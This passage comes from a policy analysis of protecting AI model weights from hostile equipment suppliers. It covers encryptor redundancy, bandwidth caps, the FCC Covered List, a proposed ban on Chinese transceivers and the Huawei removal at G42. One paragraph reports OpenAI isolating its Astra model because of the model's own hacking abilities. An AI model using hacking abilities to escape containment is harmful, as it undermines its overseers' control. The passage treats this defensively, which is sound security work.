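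The rate limit must also work when a component is hostile. If it is a setting in the switch at the edge of the site, the switch's supplier can remove it. The draft calls for hardware that cannot exceed the set rate, so that the cap holds even when nobody has detected the theft. That hardware has to come from a supplier the operator trusts, or the operator could put two limiters from different suppliers in series. An attacker would then need to control both, because the slower one would set the speed.

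Nor does a cap on volume protect an encryption key, which would pass through a 0.5-megabit connection in a fraction of a second.

### When does a second supplier help?

The draft requires every connection between SL5 facilities to pass through at least two encryptors in a row, each from a different manufacturer. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products. Each encryptor must also pass a US government test at a level that includes protection against physical tampering.

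The inner encryptor encrypts the readable data, and the outer one encrypts the result again with a different key. A hostile outer encryptor therefore has nothing readable to leak. A hostile inner encryptor has access to all the readable data, but the outer one encrypts whatever it sends toward the other site, so someone tapping the line can read the data only if both encryptors fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 5 percent chance of being hostile. The chance that both encryptors are hostile is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, which is one-twentieth of the risk with a single supplier.

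Now suppose instead that ten components from ten suppliers each have direct access to readable weights, and that any one of them could leak the weights. The chance that at least one is hostile is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Mixing vendors helps confidentiality when an attacker must defeat all of them. If defeating any one of them is enough, each additional supplier makes theft more likely. For example, an adversary-supplied device might do little harm to secrecy as the outer of two encryptors, but a chip from the same company could do a great deal inside an accelerator.

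Two encryptors in a row reduce availability, however, because either one can cut the link. The table compares four ways to connect two sites. It counts each matching pair of encryptors at the two ends of a link as one encryptor, and assumes that each pair comes from a different supplier.

| Arrangement | Chance that an outsider could read traffic | Chance that hostile suppliers could cut off the sites |
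|---|---|---|
| One link with one encryptor | 5% | 5% |
| One link with two encryptors in a row | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two links with one encryptor each | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two links with two encryptors in a row on each | 0.5% | 0.95% |

The last arrangement does reasonably well on both counts but needs four suppliers, because if the operator bought both links' encryptors from the same two companies, either company could still cut both links.

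An encryptor should "fail closed," meaning it blocks all traffic when it breaks, whether by accident or sabotage, instead of letting data through unprotected. This protects secrecy but turns every breakdown into an outage. The draft does not settle how to design backups for these encryptors.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two encryptors are independent. Two brands may use the same chip or encryption software, or one government may have a hold over both companies. If the second encryptor were hostile in half the cases where the first one was, the chance of both failing would be 2.5 percent, ten times the figure in the table. An operator therefore has to check what is inside both products before counting two brands as two suppliers. NIST also cautions, in a passage the draft reproduces, that more variety adds complexity and can lead to configuration mistakes.

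### Can a developer still train across several sites?

Large developers already spread training over several data centers, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. The SL5 draft would make this very difficult because it requires each weight enclave to fit in one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A developer that needs to move more data than the outbound limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

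Limiting bandwidth to protect the weights also limits training, because a full set of gradients is roughly as large as the model. If a connection is so slow that a thief would need at least six months to copy a one-terabyte model, sending one full set of gradients over it would also take about six months. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so developers would have to reduce that traffic enormously by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often.

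Thiergart and colleagues give an example of what might work, though they call it speculative. Several sites would each do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and couriers would carry the updates between sites once a day. They concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their draft's rules.

A secure long-distance connection would remove much of the difficulty, but the draft leaves open whether any such link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several approved encryptors in a row. A related question is whether commercial encryptors are good enough or developers need the stronger "Type 1" models, which the NSA certifies and only the government and its contractors can buy.

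For shorter distances, the draft is already stricter than the usual rules for secure government rooms. Those rules require hardened, alarmed conduit around cables that carry unencrypted secrets. The draft would require this conduit for all weight-enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including encrypted traffic between buildings.

If the draft keeps these rules, a developer would have to fit its largest training run into one facility with enough power and cooling for all of it, which would make the site a more obvious target for sabotage. The draft calls for evidence on the security of long links and on new training methods, and says this evidence may change the requirements.

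### What laboratories say they have adopted

Developers have adopted some of these measures, though mostly against criminals and not against hostile suppliers.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on the data that can leave the systems holding its weights. The company called these limits its most unusual control and expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very hard to copy a model before someone noticed. Imposing the limits also forced its engineers to learn where data was leaving its systems, which helped them detect problems. The report also says that a second person must approve any access to weights, that Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors, and that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks.

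By February 2026 Anthropic had listed ten controls, most of which make it harder to use a stolen password or an infected laptop. For example, privileged users must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations. The limit on outbound traffic is the control most relevant to a hostile component, but the company describes it only as a network-level restriction and doesn't say which devices enforce it. If ordinary switches do, the limit wouldn't protect the weights when one of those switches was hostile.

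Anthropic says that defending against states with novel attack methods, the attackers that matter most here, requires more investment than it has yet made. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's later report, adds that by Anthropic's account no frontier developer has reached that level of security. In the later report, Anthropic also warned that it was using more computing sites, from providers whose security varies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's Security Level 3, which is consistent with Anthropic's description.

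Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something close to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams. The company says it cannot commit to this alone, because a developer that paused to improve its protections could fall behind less careful rivals. This is also a serious objection to SL5, because its measures cost more and slow research more.

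OpenAI has said less about how its protections work. It lists access controls, infrastructure hardening, monitoring and controls on outgoing data. An earlier account, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, mentions private network links and a requirement that several people approve any access to unreleased weights. For the overseas sites in its Stargate data center project, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" and a design that trusts no device merely because it is on the internal network. That principle is right for a mixed-vendor site, but the description is too general to show whether the protections would still work if a network switch were hostile.

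In August 2026 OpenAI also paused some work on its Astra model and added isolated test environments and tighter network restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI was responding to the model's own hacking abilities, so these measures are mainly meant to contain the model, although such isolation can also hinder theft of the weights. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. There is no comparable public figure for the cost of an air gap.

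Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity this isolation loses. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, including air-gapped operation, and was running real workloads in it to measure the lost productivity. The prototype did not include matching physical security. Anthropic had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future."

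Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. As part of that project, it began signing all the text its models send between internal systems. Signing lets the receiving system detect changes made along the way, regardless of who supplied the equipment in between. By October, the signature checks had caught one rare, harmless error.

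## Which equipment do governments exclude, and has removal been verified?

Encryption and signatures let a developer use a network switch it distrusts, but governments have more often tried to exclude such equipment. Exclusion is easier to explain than containment, and it also protects against a supplier turning off its own equipment, which encryption cannot prevent. However, exclusion requires deciding exactly which equipment to remove and checking that it was removed.

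An AI developer may not know whose chips are in its switches, whereas the phone companies covered by British, Australian and EU 5G policy knew whose base stations they had bought.

### An American rule for data centers abroad

The US government wrote one exclusion rule specifically for data centers that receive advanced AI chips. It is paragraph 3 of the guidelines for Data Center Validated End Users, foreign operators that the Commerce Department vets in advance so they can receive the chips without a license for each shipment. The rule required operators to end their dependence on equipment on the FCC's Covered List, and on advanced chips and networking gear from certain listed countries. The six-month rule on outbound data comes from the same guidelines.

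Because the paragraph listed both products and countries, it also covered Chinese networking gear from companies that no US agency had singled out. Read broadly, it might also have covered optical transceivers, a requirement few operators could have met. The guidelines applied only to operators abroad, so an American data center could keep equipment that a foreign applicant would have had to give up.

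The paragraph's legal status has been unclear since May 2025. That month, the government announced in a press release that it would rescind the wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but it left the text in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

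The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework, effective November 19, 2026. The bureau said it had never enforced the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as removing "most of" the framework, including its export classification for model weights, while keeping a few provisions.

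That doesn't settle whether paragraph 3 is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the program for vetted data centers before the framework existed, so the program could continue without it. The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the guidelines, but its summary doesn't mention them. An operator would have to read the amended text to know whether paragraph 3 is still binding. Even if it is, it describes what the US government once thought a safe site should look like and isn't evidence of what any site has done.

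The new controls mainly concern a data center's customers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. A site that uses Huawei switches throughout could still satisfy the controls described in the summary.

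### How the Covered List keeps products out

In the United States, the main tool for excluding equipment is the FCC's Covered List. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone can import, advertise or sell them, and products on the list cannot get it. Morrison Foerster explains that models the FCC authorized before the listing may stay on the market, but any new model or variant needs a new authorization. The FCC can add a product only after Congress or a national security body determines that it poses an unacceptable risk.

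The FCC published the first list in March 2021, with equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It later added the American services of some Chinese phone companies and the products of the Russian security firm Kaspersky. Since December 2025 it has also added whole categories of foreign-made goods. *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, lists these as drones and their key parts, routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

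These newer entries are based on where a product is made, and they cover every foreign country, including allies. The router entry, which the FCC announced as a measure on consumer routers, also applied to American brands. Netgear, Adtran and Amazon's eero all needed special Pentagon approval for their foreign-made models.

Section 889 of a 2018 defense act may matter more to some AI developers than the Covered List. The section bars federal agencies from buying or using certain equipment from the same five Chinese companies, and it restricts agencies from working with some contractors that use it. The Covered List stops new products from entering the market, while Section 889 can affect equipment a contractor has already installed. A developer that sells its models to the government therefore has a reason to look for old Huawei equipment in its buildings.

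Taking out installed equipment is expensive. Congress provided about $1.9 billion to help smaller American phone companies remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to 观察者网.

### The July 2026 order on hidden parts

Until recently, a listed company's chip could usually enter the United States inside another company's product. The FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (FCC 26-50, 2026) was meant to end this. The FCC will no longer authorize a new device that contains a "logic-bearing" part from a listed company if the list would bar the same device made entirely by that company.

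A part is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and runs on timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. This definition covers practically any modern chip but excludes brackets, plain cables, simple resistors and bare battery cells. The FCC names baseboard management controllers (BMCs) as parts that contain logic and govern other controllers.

The FCC reasons that a function hidden in a chip is hard to find and remove, which is consistent with the research on firmware. Because the buyer can't see whose chips are inside a device, the FCC made the device's maker responsible for checking.

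Press reports conflicted on whether the order covered optical transceivers. In August, Li reported that the FCC's controls now extended to them, but in September, Lee and Cheng reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided the curbs. Based on the text of the order, both reports could be partly right.

A transceiver with digital electronics fits the definition of a logic-bearing part, and two of the comments that the FCC quotes in support of its decision give transceivers as an example. But the order applies only to parts made by companies on the Covered List. Innolight and Eoptolink, the leading Chinese suppliers, are not on it. The Pentagon has put Innolight on its own list of Chinese military companies, but that does not trigger the FCC's rule.

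| New equipment | Effect of the July 2026 order |
|---|---|
| American-brand switch with a Huawei chip inside | The FCC will not authorize it |
| The same switch with a chip from an unlisted Chinese company | None |
| Switch with a digital part that Huawei made outside China | The FCC will not authorize it, because the maker counts and the location does not |
| Transceiver that Innolight made in China | None, because Innolight is not on the Covered List |
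| Switch with a metal bracket from Huawei | None |
| Another company's hardware running Huawei firmware | None for now |

The FCC had considered a much wider ban on parts from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. That ban would have covered Innolight. The commission declined to adopt it "at this time" because few commenters had supported it with evidence and many had described enormous practical problems, but it left the question open for a later order.

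The July order does not cover firmware or other software, which is a serious gap for data centers. If a listed company wrote the BMC software for another company's board, as AMI does for many server makers, the order would not stop the FCC from authorizing the product. The FCC said it left software out because the comments lacked support for including it and enforcement would be difficult, and it has asked for further comment.

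The order also doesn't affect models that the FCC authorized earlier. Those switches may stay on sale even if they contain a Huawei chip, and their owners may keep using them. In 2025 the FCC created a process for blocking further imports and sales of authorized models, but owners could still keep using equipment they already have.

Enforcement depends heavily on what manufacturers say about their own products. Companies applying for certification must attest that their equipment isn't covered, and the FCC can revoke an authorization if the attestation was false. Equipment without a radio, which includes most data center switches, generally goes through a lighter process in which the supplier declares the equipment compliant. The FCC has only proposed a register of products that go through this process, and is still asking whether to make manufacturers disclose their hardware and software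 parts lists. An AI developer that wants to know whose chips are in its switches will have to ask for such a list itself.

Exclusion can also block security updates. Under the FCC's 2025 rules, owners of older foreign-made routers would have stopped receiving updates once routers were added to the list, because the rules treated an update as a change to a banned product. The commission had to waive this restriction, and the waiver now lasts until 2029. This was probably the right decision, since unpatched flaws enabled much of the Salt Typhoon campaign. But the waiver also lets suppliers the government distrusts keep sending code to their installed devices.

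### Should the United States ban Chinese transceivers?

The ban that Reuters described in August would cover transceivers, which the July order left out. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story, reported on November 11, 2026 that the FCC was still working on the ban. The commission had not discussed it in public. The September reports that transceivers had escaped restriction were therefore accurate about the July order but gave little indication of what might follow.

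Supporters of a ban don't need to show that anyone has found a malicious transceiver. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the FCC that users often have no idea where such parts come from, and that the risks are especially high in data centers. The House Select Committee on China argued that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres." Kaushik argues for acting before the data centers are built.

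The opponents' arguments are mostly about supply. Microsoft and other companies met White House officials a few weeks after the August report to warn them of shortages. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, told Reuters that a ban could arguably halt data center construction, because chips that companies have already bought would sit idle without transceivers to connect them. Some data centers need millions of transceivers.

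The companies have an interest in avoiding a ban, but independent estimates support what they say about supply. AsiaOne cites a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which found that the American makers Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors. *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻”* (王, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Cignal AI that replacing those vendors would take years even if factories elsewhere expanded.

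New American production is starting small. In October, the US company Starman and Taiwan's Gemtek announced a $45 million joint venture to make 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules in the United States. 王 reports that Microsoft alone had $45.2 billion of capital spending in one recent quarter, about a thousand times as much.

Miller's warning is more convincing about a sudden halt to all Chinese modules than about the ban Reuters described, which would apply only to new models. If the FCC used its normal procedure, cloud companies could keep buying modules it had already authorized. The ban would affect them when they needed a faster generation, or when a manufacturer changed a part and the revised module needed a new authorization. Part changes could become a problem quickly. Within two months of adding routers to its list, the FCC began granting one-year waivers for hardware changes because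 manufacturers could not get some of the original parts.

Officials are considering a compromise. Two of Reuters' sources said the ban might cover only modules that carry at least 3.2 terabits per second, twice the speed of the 1.6-terabit modules now reaching AI clusters. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of the faster modules to ramp up until 2028, or widespread installation until 2029. The compromise would therefore give American manufacturers time to expand and let cloud companies finish the data centers they are building.

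This would do almost nothing to protect model weights before 2028, because developers would keep training on clusters full of Chinese modules until at least then, and those modules could stay in use afterward. A developer worried about theft in the meantime would still need to encrypt the links between its accelerators. With those links encrypted, the main danger from the modules would be interruption.

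The best case for a ban is therefore about availability, but a hasty ban would cause the shortage that the United States fears China might cause. A gradual ban makes more sense, provided it leads someone to build factories. A purchasing commitment or a subsidy might achieve this with less disruption, though neither would stop a cloud company from choosing the cheaper Chinese module.

The ban's reach would depend on its wording. A ban on named companies would cover the modules that Innolight assembles in Thailand, which a ban on modules made in China would not, but it could miss a new, unlisted company. A ban modeled on the router entry would cover all modules made abroad, including those from American companies with foreign factories. It isn't clear from public reports which version the FCC is considering.

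In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne. As described, the bill would not cover a private company's training cluster.

### What happened at G42?

These rules are easier to apply to new purchases than to equipment already installed. The best-known attempt to remove Chinese equipment from an AI company's data centers was at G42, in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. G42 had used Huawei equipment and also wanted American chips. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company, and under the deal G42 removed its Huawei equipment.

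The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked into the removal. Its researchers saw some of the evidence themselves but were only told about the rest. They had more access than most outsiders get, and the evidence supports the view that G42 made a real effort, but their review fell far short of an audit.

A visitor to a data hall can see whose name is on the racks that day, but not which chips are inside them or what is installed at sites that weren't on the tour. To verify removal properly, inspectors would start with an inventory from before the removal and account for each device on it. They would then compare the remaining equipment with purchase records, scan the network for undeclared devices, and return later without warning. American and Emirati officials have not published the results of any such check. Proving that a company has no Huawei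 equipment left is harder in some ways than examining equipment already in hand, as Britain's inspectors did, because inspectors have to know where to look.

CSIS also doubted that commercial-grade security would be enough. That doubt applies even if G42 removed every Huawei device, because removal blocks only the supplier's own access, and a hostile state would still have other ways in.

Later chip approvals came with conditions, but few details are public. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement described these only in general terms and did not specify whether they exclude particular vendors, who checks compliance, or what would happen if a company broke them.

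There may be good reasons to keep some of this private, since a detailed list of a site's defenses would help an attacker. But the names of excluded vendors and the frequency of inspections are not very sensitive. Britain published far more about Huawei, including its inspectors' failures, without apparent harm to its networks.

The United States has since relaxed its export controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On July 10, 2026, it began allowing the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, to obtain advanced chips without a license (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The reasons Freifeld reports are the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, and none is a finding about equipment.

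This makes it harder to know what G42 still has to do. A license condition has less force once the company no longer needs the license, although the government may have written similar conditions into its approval of the company. Microsoft's agreement with G42 might also keep the Huawei ban in force, since a private contract does not depend on export rules. The July change covered only the Emirates, so it did not apply to Humain.

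### What stays behind after removal

Suppose that an operator has removed every Huawei device from its buildings, and that inspectors have confirmed it. Some of the risk would remain.

The site still has to connect to outside networks, usually through local phone companies that may themselves use Huawei equipment. Even if the operator encrypts everything it sends, whoever controls the phone company's equipment could record when large transfers happen or cut the site off. The operator can reduce the risk of being cut off by renting lines from two companies, after checking that they don't both depend on the same supplier.

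Chinese parts may also remain inside the replacement equipment. The FCC's July order governs sales in the United States, so it helps a buyer in Abu Dhabi only when the manufacturer sells the same model in both markets.

The engineers who ran the old equipment are harder to replace than the equipment itself. They know how the site is laid out, and some may have worked closely with the supplier's technicians for years. Treating them as suspects because they were trained on the supplier's equipment would be unfair and bad security practice. The sensible response is to end the supplier's accounts and maintenance contracts and to apply the same rules to all staff, such as requiring two people for any access to the weights.

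Removing a device does not undo what it did while it was installed, and this may be the biggest problem. A hostile switch could have recorded passwords that administrators still use, and a hostile management device could have altered the firmware of servers that remain in place. The operator should replace every password and key that the old equipment could have exposed, and reinstall or check the firmware on every machine it could have controlled. Inspectors who only count Huawei devices will not learn whether the operator has taken these steps.

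If an operator removes the equipment and cleans up before any frontier weights arrive, the supplier has no chance to copy them. But if the weights were already on site, even a perfect removal cannot show that they are still secret, so the developer would have to search any surviving network records for signs of a large transfer.
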